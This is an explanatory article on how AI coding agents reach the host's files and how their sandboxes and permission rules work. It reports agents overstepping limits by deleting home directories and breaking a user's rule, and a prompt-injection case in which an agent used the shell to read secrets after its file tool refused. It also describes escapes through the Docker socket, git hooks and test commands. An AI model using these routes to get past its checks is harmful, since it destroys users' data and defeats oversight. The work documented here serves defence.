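# Direct filesystem access for AI models: deployment configurations and startup checks

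## How a model comes to read and write files

An AI model has direct filesystem access when the operations it requests can read or change files on the computer it is working on (the host), beyond a disposable copy or a set of files provided for the task. Coding assistants that run in a terminal are the most familiar example. They open and edit source code on the same disk that holds the user's letters and saved passwords. A startup check is any test run before the model acts to find out which of the host's files the model can reach. How a model's text output leads to changes on a disk determines what such a test can examine.

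A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file itself. A separate program, the harness, sends the model text, carries out the operations the model requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, a short structured message that names an operation and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes a contract in which the developer lists the available operations and the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's models work the same way. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model learns when to propose a call from examples of tool use in its training.

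### From a request to a permission decision

Suppose someone opens a terminal in the Downloads folder of a Linux laptop, starts a harness and types "tidy this folder". The harness sends the model much more than those three words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the first prompt of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The prompt contains, in order, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions with a list of writable folders, a message giving the current directory, and the user's request. The model can tell that "this folder" means Downloads only because the harness has put the path in the prompt.

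The model's first output will probably be a tool call that lists the folder's contents. In Bolin's example, the call gives a tool named "shell" the command `cat README.md`, which prints that file, and a directory to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the printed text to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a message with no tool call. For the Downloads folder, the model might use later rounds to create a subfolder called Invoices and then move a file into it with `mv`.

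To run `mv`, the harness starts a new process, which is a running program. The operating system records a user ID for each process, a number that identifies the account of a person or background service. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process (one started by another process) inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs. The person's login starts a terminal, the terminal starts the harness, and the harness starts `mv`, so they all have the same user ID unless a program in the chain is built to change it.

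`mv` cannot access the disk directly either. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel first finds the file that the name refers to. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page, it starts from the process's root directory if the name begins with a slash, and otherwise from the process's current directory. It then looks up each component of the name in turn. If the process lacks search permission for any directory along the way, the lookup fails with "Permission denied". If a component is a symbolic link (a small file that holds another path), the kernel follows it, up to 40 links for one name. A path that appears to stay inside Downloads can therefore lead outside it.

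The kernel then checks the file's permissions. Each file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, divided into three sets of read, write and execute bits. The kernel uses the first set if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third for everybody else. For example, a file might belong to user 1000, with bits that let the owner read and write, the group read, and others do nothing. A harness that user 1000 launched can rewrite the file, but the same harness under an unrelated account cannot read it. For a directory, the write bit governs adding, renaming and removing entries, so whether the move succeeds depends more on the permissions of Downloads and Invoices than on those of the file being moved.

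The superuser account, called root and numbered 0, bypasses the permission checks on reading and writing. Linux divides root's power into separate privileges, two of which concern files. One overrides the permission checks almost completely, and the other allows reading any file and searching any directory. A harness launched as root has both, so the nine permission bits don't restrict what it reads or writes.

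The kernel compares numbers in this procedure without checking whether a model issued the command. If the permissions allow both, a command can delete the folder's contents as well as sort them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, reports that such agents run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. So does every part of the agent, including the code that builds the prompt, parses the model's reply, dispatches the tool call and asks the user for approval. The approval code may stop a bad command, but if a bug lets a call bypass it, the kernel will still allow whatever the user's permissions allow.

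### Mounts, containers and virtual machines

Permission bits determine whether a process may use a file it can name, and a second group of mechanisms changes which files it can name.

A mount attaches a filesystem to a path. After someone mounts a USB stick at `/data`, that path leads to the stick, and the directory's earlier contents are hidden until the stick is unmounted. Linux can also give a process a private set of mounts or a different root directory. The process cannot move above its root because the parent of `/` is `/`. Two processes can therefore use the same path and reach different files.

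A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own root directory and mounts, usually with other limits added. Its `/home` may be an empty directory that is deleted with the container, or it may be the user's real home directory, if whoever set up the container mounted it there. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer, with its own kernel and disk, and the host's files appear inside only if someone shares them.

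A sandbox is any restriction of this kind that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces. It may not cover every tool the model can use. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Zhang and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a sandbox confines the shell but the harness resolves a tool's path outside it.

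### Ambient authority

The harness in the Downloads example gave the kernel a file name, without a key, password or permit for that file, and the kernel looked up who was making the request. *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls this ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone permitted to enter.

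The standard example is the system call that opens a file. The Linux manual's *open(2)* page lists its arguments as a path, a set of flags (read, write and so on) and, in some cases, the permissions for a newly created file. None of these is a credential, so a program that acts for several people cannot specify in the call which of them it is opening the file for.

Ambient authority is also coarse. Miller and colleagues observe that systems built on per-file permission lists grant rights to user accounts, and that they knew of none that granted rights to individual processes. Permission bits alone therefore can't distinguish a harness from a text editor started by the same person. To give the editor access to a diary but keep the harness out, that person must run the harness under a different account or in a sandbox.

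The alternative is a capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. (Linux also uses "capabilities" for the separate privileges into which it divides root's power, but those are different.) File descriptors on ordinary systems are similar. When a program opens a file, it receives a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file, and later reads and writes use the descriptor instead of the file's name. A child process inherits copies of its parent's open descriptors, according to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page. A tool process can therefore have a working connection to a file that it could not open by name, and a check that only tries to open files by name will not detect it.

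### The confused deputy

The best-known account of how ambient authority goes wrong is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he describes as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, which sat in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory.

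The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The customer presumably had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to name them. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to extend the list of refused files whenever the system gained another sensitive file. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy concludes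 that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, where the customer would supply a token for the output file instead of a name, and could not supply a token they did not have.

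A harness is in almost the same position as Hardy's compiler when a company runs it as a shared service, under an account that can read all departments' files, and it takes requests from employees who may each read only their own. The kernel checks only the service's account, not the permissions of the employee making the request. The problem doesn't arise when one person runs the harness under their own account and writes every word the model reads, because there is only one party with one set of permissions.

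Text written by other people can also influence what the model does, though less visibly. A model tidying Downloads may open a document, whose contents then go into the prompt and can influence the next tool call. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. The call runs with all the permissions of the user's account, even though the document's author has no account on the laptop. Hardy's compiler wrote to only two places, its statistics file and the file the customer named. A harness with a shell tool will pass on any path in the model's output, which makes Hardy's objections to screening calls by file name even harder to overcome.

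### Where the weights run and where the tool calls run

A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and running the model means computing with them. A model whose weights are in a distant data centre may still be able to read and write files on the user's machine, and running a model on that machine does not by itself give it access to the files there.

In a hosted chat service with no file tools, a model asked to tidy a folder can only give advice, perhaps with a list of `mv` commands for the user to copy, and the service runs none of them. A provider may add tools that it executes itself, which let the model work on files stored on the provider's disks. Xu and colleagues describe OpenAI's version, a hosted container with its own filesystem, which holds material placed there for the model to work on but not the user's Downloads folder.

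The harness can run in different places while the model stays where it is. As described above, Codex CLI sends its prompts over the network and runs the resulting shell commands on the user's machine. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code's loop and tools are the same everywhere, but the place where code executes changes. Tool calls from the same model in one conversation may act on different computers, because Anthropic defines a shell tool that the developer's application must execute and also provides a code-execution tool that runs on Anthropic's servers.

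When the weights also run on the user's machine, the model's access to files need not change. Bolin explains that the address to which Codex CLI sends its prompts is a setting, and that any service that implements the same interface will work. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) concludes that the harness is independent of the model. If the setting points to a model on the laptop, that model's tool calls go to the same harness, under the same account, with the same access to Downloads. Conversely, a person can run a model locally in a chat window with no tools. The program that runs the model must read the weights file, and like any process it has an account with permissions, but the model's text has no way to use them.

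File access depends on where tool calls run and under which account, not on where the model's weights are. If the model is remote, though, the harness sends the contents of every file it reads for the model to the provider as part of the next prompt.

### Three moments called startup

"At startup" can mean when the machine boots, when the harness launches or when a session begins, and different information is available to a check at each point.

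At boot, the system loads the kernel, mounts disks and starts background services. A check that runs at this point can inspect the disks, the mounts made so far, the accounts and the file permissions. It usually cannot inspect the harness, which has not started yet, or determine which account will launch it and from which folder. A harness installed as a background service is the exception, since its service definition can fix the account in advance. Boot-time programs also often run as root, so if one of them can open a file, that is almost no evidence that an ordinary account could open it too.

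At launch, a check can examine the harness process's user ID, groups, current directory, root directory and mounts, most of which the harness inherits from the process that started it. The harness also reads its settings, which Codex CLI keeps in a file in the user's home directory. A check that runs inside the harness or as its child process starts with the same identity and view of the filesystem, but one run from another terminal or container may differ in both.

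A session begins when a conversation does. By then the harness has chosen a working folder and assembled the list of tools and the description of permissions that go into the first prompt, so a check can compare that description with what the process can actually do. In a command-line tool, launch and session start may be a second apart. A desktop application or a service may launch once and open sessions for weeks, each in a different folder, and a check made at launch doesn't cover those folders. Even a check made at session start can go out of date, because settings can change later. Bolin describes how Codex adds a new message to the prompt when the sandbox settings or the working directory change partway through a conversation.

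## Setups that give a model access to the host's files

A startup check has to cover every route by which a tool call can reach the host's disk. A harness often has several routes, and different components restrict them. On some routes, the only limit is the permissions of the account that launched the harness.

### Built-in file tools

Most coding agents come with tools for reading, searching and editing files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these are called Read, Grep, Glob, Edit and Write. When the model requests one of them, the harness performs the operation itself instead of passing a command to a shell. The kernel would let Read open the user's tax returns just as it would a file in the Downloads folder.

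Any narrower limit comes from the harness's own code. Claude Code checks each request against a list of permission rules before the tool runs. According to Anthropic, Read, Grep and Glob by default work without a prompt inside the working directory but need the user's approval to open anything outside it. A user can also add a rule that denies access to a path. Zed's *Sandboxing*, a guide to the AI agent in the Zed code editor, describes a similar arrangement in which permission settings, not the operating-system sandbox, control the agent's file tools.

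A permission rule restricts only the tools that check it. Freitag, writing about Claude Code's permissions, gives the example of a rule that denies Read access to `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. The Read tool won't open the file, and Claude Code leaves it out of directory listings, but the model can still try `cat .env` in the shell. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands, so keeping the passwords secret then depends on the user reading the prompt before approving the command.

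### A shell

A shell tool runs any command the model writes, so without further restrictions the model can read or change any file that the tool's user account can. Harnesses limit this access by screening the text of commands, running them in a sandbox, or both.

Alderson, in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, shows that the text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. Suppose an agent may write files in one project and run only `go build` and `go test`, which compile and test programs in the Go language. The agent finds that the disk is nearly full and wrongly decides to clear the home directory. It can write a "test" that deletes the directory and then run `go test`, with the same effect as `rm -rf ~`. A script saved as `.git/hooks/pre-commit` would also run when the agent made a permitted `git commit`. Alderson's examples are hypothetical, but they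 rely only on normal tool behavior, since a test command is meant to run the project's code.

A sandbox doesn't have this weakness, because the operating system applies it to the running command and every process the command starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses the Seatbelt framework on macOS and the bubblewrap program on Linux. According to Anthropic, sandboxed shell commands can write to the working directory, other directories the user has added and a temporary directory. They can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user denies specific paths. Even inside the writable directories, the sandbox blocks changes to files that Claude Code and other programs load automatically, such as settings files, shell startup files and Git hooks. Otherwise, a command could plant a hook that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

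Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a classifier model reviews the request, or Claude Code refuses it automatically. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without review. A rule that already allows the command also allows the unsandboxed retry. Users can turn off these retries or list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

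### Tool servers and plugins

Many harnesses connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. A local MCP server is a separate program that the harness starts on the user's machine. The harness sends it requests, and the server opens files itself. A permission rule can stop the model from calling the server's tools, but once a call goes through, only the server's code and the permissions of the account it runs under limit what it opens. For example, a server with a tool for searching the user's notes could read the whole home directory during a search.

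Claude Code's sandbox does not cover local MCP servers. Anthropic lists other components that run outside it with the user's full access, including hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor). When the model uses Claude Code to open applications and control the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, and each application has its own access to files. Claude Code restricts this use through permission prompts for individual applications.

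Zed also leaves language servers and extensions outside its sandbox. In Zed's example of the consequence, an agent working in a Rust project writes only inside the project folder, where it has permission, but adds a malicious procedural macro, which is code that runs while the project compiles. The language server, rust-analyzer, then runs the macro automatically with its own, wider access.

To restrict the whole harness, Anthropic publishes the sandbox runtime, a package in research preview that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to an entire process. When a user launches Claude Code through it, the file tools, MCP servers and hooks run under the same limits as the shell commands. The package can also wrap a single MCP server. Containers and virtual machines restrict all of these components too when the whole harness runs inside them.

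### A container with host folders mounted

The folders mounted into a container determine which host files the model can access. Mounting a single project exposes only that project, but if the user's home directory is mounted with read and write access, the container protects almost nothing in it. A read-only mount prevents the model from changing files but still lets it read them.

OpenClaw can run its tools in Docker containers. It has three settings for access to the agent's workspace, the folder it works in. With `none`, the default when the sandbox is on, tools get an isolated workspace. With `ro`, they can read the real workspace, and with `rw`, they can also change it. An administrator can mount other host folders in the container. These mounts bypass the container's private filesystem and give tools whatever access the administrator chose.

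By default, OpenClaw refuses to mount system directories such as `/etc`, credential folders such as `~/.ssh`, and anything outside an approved set of locations. It resolves symbolic links before comparing paths, so a link inside an approved folder cannot be used to mount a forbidden one. These checks are part of OpenClaw's code, so they do not apply when somebody starts a container by hand with Docker's `-v` option, which mounts a host folder.

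### A container with Docker's control socket

Docker's background service, the daemon, creates containers for programs that send it requests through a socket, a special file usually at `/var/run/docker.sock`. Alderson notes that people often mount this socket into an agent's container so that test suites can start their own containers. The agent can then use the socket to get out of its container.

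A process in the agent's container can ask the daemon to create a second container with the host's root directory mounted at, for example, `/host`. According to OpenClaw, the daemon resolves paths on the host, so it mounts the host's real root rather than the agent container's. The process can then run a command in the second container that reads or rewrites `/host/home`. The first container's list of mounts doesn't change, so a check that searched it for home directories would find nothing, even though the model could now reach all of them. Like Hardy's compiler, the daemon uses its own authority on a path that its caller chose.

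For this reason Anthropic warns that allowing the socket "effectively grants access to the host system". Zed's sandbox stops commands from opening sockets of this type, and OpenClaw blocks mounting the Docker socket into its tool containers. But OpenClaw's own service needs the socket when it runs in a container, because it uses the host's daemon to start the tool containers beside it. Running the service in a container therefore does little to protect the host from the service.

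Claude Code has a related problem because the `docker` command does not work inside its sandbox. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Sandboxing* suggested excluding every `docker` command from the sandbox. By October Anthropic was recommending narrower exclusions, such as `docker compose`, and warning that even this one can still let the model bypass the sandbox. Compose reads a file that describes the containers to start and the folders to mount in them. The model can write that file in the project and then run the excluded command, which has the user's full access.

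### A virtual machine with shared folders

A model can be root inside a virtual machine without being root on the host, and it can reach the host's files only through shared folders. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, works this way. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, the `sbx run` command shares the current directory, and the agent can read, change and delete everything in it, including hidden files, build scripts and Git hooks. A user who runs the command from their home directory therefore shares all of it.

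Docker blocks access to the rest of the host's filesystem and to the host's Docker daemon, and no policy setting can lift those blocks. The agent gets a private Docker daemon inside the virtual machine, so it can start containers without the host's control socket. Supported agents also get a store of skills (reusable instructions and scripts) that several sandboxes share. The store is read-only by default. If a user makes it writable for one sandbox, the agent there can change skills that other sandboxes will load.

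On Windows, Zed's agent can use a sandbox only inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), where the path `/mnt/c` leads to the Windows drive. On Linux, Zed keeps the file the user approved open and refers to it by its descriptor, to make sure that the path still leads to that file. The shared Windows drive weakens the sandbox because WSL does not guarantee that a descriptor for a file there will keep referring to the same file, so a write could in principle land outside the approved folder. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and failed, but they found no documentation that rules it out.

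### A long-running assistant service

Some assistants, such as OpenClaw, run in the background for weeks and take requests from several conversations. OpenClaw's background process, the Gateway, always runs on the host. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so its tools also run on the host, with whatever access the service's account has.

OpenClaw has two settings that turn the sandbox on. The `all` setting sandboxes every session, while `non-main` sandboxes group chats and channels but leaves the agent's main session on the host. OpenClaw's minimal example of a sandboxed configuration uses `non-main`, so for someone who copies it, the model still works directly on the host's files in the main session.

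In the sessions it covers, OpenClaw's sandbox contains more tools than Claude Code's, because the tools for reading, writing and editing files run inside it along with the shell. Elevated execution sends chosen commands back to the host. The path-resolution gap that Zhang and colleagues described is also a reason to be cautious about the file tools.

### Current defaults compared

The table lists each product's default and the month that description applies to. If the sandbox is off by default, the read and write columns describe what it allows when turned on.

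| Product | Sandbox by default | Reads | Writes | What the sandbox covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | Off | Almost the whole computer | Working directory, directories the user adds, a temporary directory | Shell commands; not file tools, local MCP servers or hooks |
| Codex (May 2026) | On in the default permissions mode | Files, with no directory limit given | The workspace | Commands and Codex's own file operations |
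| OpenClaw (July 2026) | Off | An isolated workspace | An isolated workspace | Shell and file tools; not the Gateway or elevated commands |
| Zed (August 2026) | Apparently on | Most of the filesystem | Open project folders except Git's internal files; a temporary location | Terminal and web-fetch tools |
| Docker Sandboxes (October 2026) | Always on | The shared folder and the skills store | The shared folder | The whole agent |

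Zed apparently sandboxes by default, since its settings include one that turns sandboxing off and none that turns it on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes for Codex. In `read-only`, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In `workspace-write`, the usual mode for local work, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes the restrictions on files and the network. Users can switch modes during a session. As Bolin noted, tools from outside servers have to supply their own limits.

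Claude Code, Codex and Zed all restrict writing much more than reading. By default, all three stop a sandboxed command from changing a diary kept outside the project, but Claude Code and Zed let the command read it. Claude Code's permission prompts apply even with the sandbox off.

Sandboxing also depends on the operating system. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox and runs commands unrestricted, while Codex has its own Windows sandbox. Defaults also change within months. In May 2026 Anthropic listed the working directory as the only place where Claude Code's sandboxed commands could write by default. By October it had added the temporary directory and any directories the user had attached to the session.

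### Rules on tools and restrictions on processes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined where agents enforce limits of this kind. (Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs.) They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, covering files, processes, memory and 16 other areas, and looked for an equivalent of each in coding agents. Only 11 carried over intact, and 65 were missing. Another 26 were degraded, meaning that the protection depends on the model following instructions or the check can be bypassed by another route. The remaining 14 worked too differently for the usual reasoning to apply. Nine of the 12 file mechanisms were missing, including agent-specific file permissions and a restricted view of the filesystem.

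These totals describe protections inside the agent. A sandbox around the whole agent does not change any of them, so the totals do not mean that a well-isolated deployment has 65 gaps in its boundary. Most of the verdicts, 84 in all, come from analysis of documentation and design. The thirteen experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded.

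Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in fresh containers, all with the same model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed what the harness blocks regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually with five runs per condition. They repeated tests in up to three permission modes: the default, one for edits, and one that bypasses permissions.

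One experiment tested whether three agents, including Gemini CLI, could write a marker file outside the project folder. The methods were the file tool, a shell command, a symbolic link and a path containing `..`, which means the parent directory. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused, but the other two agents' file tools did not. A shell command wrote the file under all three. When a real model was given the task in Gemini CLI, with no attacker involved, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused.

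Li and colleagues conclude that access checks are implemented in individual tools, not in the process. The experiment shows this for Gemini CLI in bypass mode, but the conclusion is too broad for Codex, whose kernel sandbox restricts processes and held in the default and edits modes. Bypass mode removes that sandbox. Claude Code's approval prompt also held in the default and edits modes. The experiment had only five runs per condition, and Li and colleagues calculate that five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

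Other experiments showed the same pattern. The web-fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether an address belonged to an internal machine, but a shell command could reach that machine under all three products. In all 45 runs, sub-agents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, could write outside the project whenever the main agent could. Under all three products, a process could also read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, which often contain secret keys. Gemini CLI's model masked the secret before printing it, while Codex's model printed it unmasked in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five.

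Other tests covered files that the agents rely on. In bypass mode, all three agents could rewrite their own settings, although Li and colleagues did not test whether the changes took effect. All three also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as if the user had written it, so anyone with write access to saved conversations, including the agent, can insert instructions for a later session.

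The reason a rule on one tool does not bound the system can be put as a small calculation. For each tool *t*, let *A(t)* be the set of files that the process behind the tool could use, and let *D(t)* be the files that the tool's own rule refuses. The model can reach every file that belongs to *A(t)* but not to *D(t)* for at least one tool:

**Reach = union over all tools *t* of (*A(t)* minus *D(t)*)**

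Adding the user's diary to the rule on Read enlarges *D* for that tool alone. If the shell can still open the diary, the union still contains it. The union excludes the diary only if every tool either blocks access to it or lacks the permissions to open it. This is hard to achieve with rules when one of the tools is a shell, because shell commands can perform almost any file operation.

An operating-system restriction on the harness process reduces *A* instead. Processes that the harness starts inherit the restriction, so one change covers the file tools, the shell and local tool servers. It does not cover a service already running elsewhere, such as the Docker daemon, so the boundary must also block the daemon's socket.

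Claude Code's built-in sandbox falls between these arrangements because it restricts the shell's processes but not the harness. A sandbox setting that denies reading a path has no effect on the Read tool. However, Claude Code adds the user's Read denials to the sandbox's list, so when the sandbox is on, a Read denial covers both the file tools and sandboxed commands. The University of Vermont recommends denials in centrally managed settings for paths that Claude should never touch, and describes them as absolute because users cannot undo them. These denials don't limit what a local MCP server opens once the harness has called it.

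Even the union is incomplete, because files the model is allowed to write can become another program's instructions, as happened with the Go test, the Rust macro and the Compose file. In another example, from Zed, an agent adds a command to a project's Makefile, a file of build instructions. When the user later runs `make` in an ordinary terminal, the command runs with the user's full access. The same thing can happen with a project folder that the host shares with a container or virtual machine. Even if the boundary holds throughout the agent's session, harm can follow when somebody on the host runs the files the agent left behind.

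## What can go wrong with inherited file permissions

A harness that inherits a person's file permissions can damage anything that person could damage, even without an attacker. Judging which restrictions would help requires a threat model, a statement of what is worth protecting, what could harm it, and which parts of the system are assumed to work correctly.

### What there is to lose

The main danger with credentials, such as passwords in a `.env` file or SSH keys for other machines, is that somebody else reads them. The main danger with personal files is deletion, since family photos and tax returns are often stored on only one disk. Source code can usually be recovered from Git, but only up to the last commit, or up to the last push if the local repository is also lost. The harness's own settings are easy to replace, but a change to them may let the model do more in the next session.

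In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. (In "YOLO mode" an agent runs without asking for approval.) In 207 of the reports, someone suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Of these 207, 44% were overwrites, 39% deletions and 17% leaks of secrets, and in 42% the harm reached beyond the project folder. Among the reports that covered recovery, 23% described a total loss and another 17% a partial one.

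These are shares of published complaints, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. People are more likely to post about losing a home directory than about losing an afternoon of edits, and they can't post about a leaked key they never noticed. The labels also come partly from an AI agent, which labelled all 290 reports after the researchers had labelled 100 by hand. The researchers then reviewed its output.

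### What the designers take on trust

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandbox for commands that agents run on developers' machines. They assume a confined process may run code an attacker has influenced or read data an attacker controls. They trust the kernel, Sandlock's supervising process and the agent runtime, which is roughly the harness. Their threat model excludes kernel bugs, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng want the sandbox to deny access to the rest of the home directory by default, because the developer's SSH keys and source code are on the same machine.

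*Workspace trust*, part of Docker's documentation for Docker Sandboxes, tells users to treat any changes the agent makes in the shared project folder like a pull request (a proposed change to a project) from an untrusted contributor. The harness runs inside the virtual machine with everything else, so Docker has less need to trust it and relies instead on the virtual machine and the person who reviews the files.

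The two sets of assumptions have different weaknesses. Wang and Zheng's model doesn't cover bugs in the harness. This is a major omission because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a harness has no internal privilege boundary to contain them. Docker's arrangement should confine such a bug to the virtual machine and the shared folder, but it depends on people reading build scripts before they run them. Sandlock can hold back a command's writes, but a person still has to accept or discard them.

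### Honest mistakes by the model

The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, and in 130 of those it took an action that did not match what the user wanted. Some models misunderstood the goal, some went beyond the files they were asked to touch, and some got a command's syntax wrong. In late 2025, several such mistakes erased people's home directories or whole drives.

The earliest of these is issue 10077 in Claude Code's public GitHub repository. According to Zhong and colleagues, an `rm -rf` command, which deletes folders and their contents without asking, started from the root directory and removed all the user's own files in the home directory. The logs did not capture the exact command. In a blog post promoting its sandboxes, Docker dates the issue to 21 October and says the developer had not switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. If so, the deletion happened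 with the default protection on. It is unconfirmed whether the developer approved the command or a rule allowed it. Docker's explanation is that the permission system failed to detect how the command would expand, but this can only be a guess if the command itself is missing.

Docker also mentions thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system directories such as `/bin` and `/etc`. If that is accurate, the kernel enforced file permissions as designed. It protected the operating system, which anyone can reinstall, but let the process delete files that only this user had.

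In another case, according to Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code meant to delete a file named `~` but deleted the home directory. It had failed to escape the name, and an unquoted `~` in a shell command stands for the home directory. Docker appears to describe the same event, which it identifies as issue 12637, filed on 28 November, and says Claude Code had first created a directory named `~` by mistake. Docker places this two weeks after 21 October, so its chronology may be unreliable. Neither account gives the permission mode.

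On 27 November a user of Antigravity, Google's coding application, asked its agent to clear a project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), which links to the user's Reddit post, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` and deleted the entire D: drive. Attempts to recover the files largely failed, although PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that the user had copies of most of his work on another drive. The command ran without approval because he had chosen Turbo mode, which doesn't require approval for terminal commands. When other Reddit users criticised that choice, he replied that Google should not offer a mode that allows such a mistake. Zhong and colleagues attribute the deletion to an error in handling quotation marks in a path. Google had said only that it was investigating.

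In December a Mac user lost most of their home directory while Claude Code was cleaning up an old project. According to Claude's later explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where the first three names are project folders and the last is the home directory. Claude based this explanation on a log the user showed it, and the log itself would be better evidence. Docker lists the Desktop, Documents and the store of saved passwords among the losses. It also discusses at length the option that skips permission prompts, but doesn't state that this user had turned it on.

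In August 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor reported an incident similar to those involving Claude Code and Antigravity. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd described losing personal documents that had no backup. The user believed that Cursor's AI had supplied the command during troubleshooting. A forum reply recommended using automatic command execution only in an isolated environment, which suggests, but does not establish, that the user had turned it on.

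All five tasks concerned a project, and the commands could reach personal files only because the harness ran with the user's permissions. An operating-system rule that confined writes to the project folder would have protected the rest of the disk in each case, unless the project folder was the home directory. Restricting reads or network access would not have prevented the deletions.

Confining writes to a folder does much less to protect the files inside it. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code broke an explicit written rule by discarding three days of work that the user had set aside in Git. In another, Anthropic's Cowork assistant copied empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. The assistant probably needed write access to those documents for its task, so only a backup or an undo feature would have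 helped. With Docker's default shared folder, deleting a project file inside the sandbox also deletes it from the host, although Docker claims in its blog post that deletions inside the sandbox leave the host untouched.

These accidents still happen with newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026 in which Claude was testing a cleanup script. The test checked that the script would refuse to delete the home directory, and the script correctly identified the directory as dangerous. The test's own cleanup step then reused the variable holding the home directory's path and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources. Tom's Hardware suggests that an automatic switch to a weaker model contributed, which is plausible but unproven.

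A month later, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, Claude Code was clearing out a test copy of a project on Windows that contained 614 junctions, which are folders that point to another location on the disk. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the stored contents Git would have needed to restore them. The account relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A write restriction would have helped only if it applied to the location each junction pointed to and the live files were outside the permitted area.

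A mistake can also expose secrets. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Claude printed the full contents of three credential files into the conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords. Denying Claude read access to those files would have prevented this. Blocking network access for shell commands would not have stopped it, because the harness itself sends whatever the model reads to the provider.

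### Instructions hidden in a file or web page

Twenty-one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected involve prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. The instructions were in project files, GitHub issues and web pages.

In one demonstration, a web page led the agent in Antigravity to read credentials from a `.env` file and send them to a server the attacker controlled. A rule blocked the agent's file tool from reading the file, so the agent used the shell's `cat` command instead. The attacker needed no account on the computer because the agent ran with the user's permissions, which covered the file.

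A leak of this kind requires access to the secret and a way to send it out, so removing either one stops it. Wang and Zheng cite the "lethal trifecta", the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. They argue that a single sandbox around one process often cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step may need them all. They propose splitting the task into stages so that no stage has both network access and access to untrusted content.

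A list of approved internet addresses is a weaker remedy because an agent that may download from a code-hosting site can often post to it too, and an attacker may read the post. Wang and Zheng therefore want rules that also cover the type of request and the path on the site.

Restricting writes can prevent injected instructions from deleting files or installing something that gives the attacker lasting access, but it doesn't stop a secret from leaking. At least one of the 290 reports describes such lasting access.

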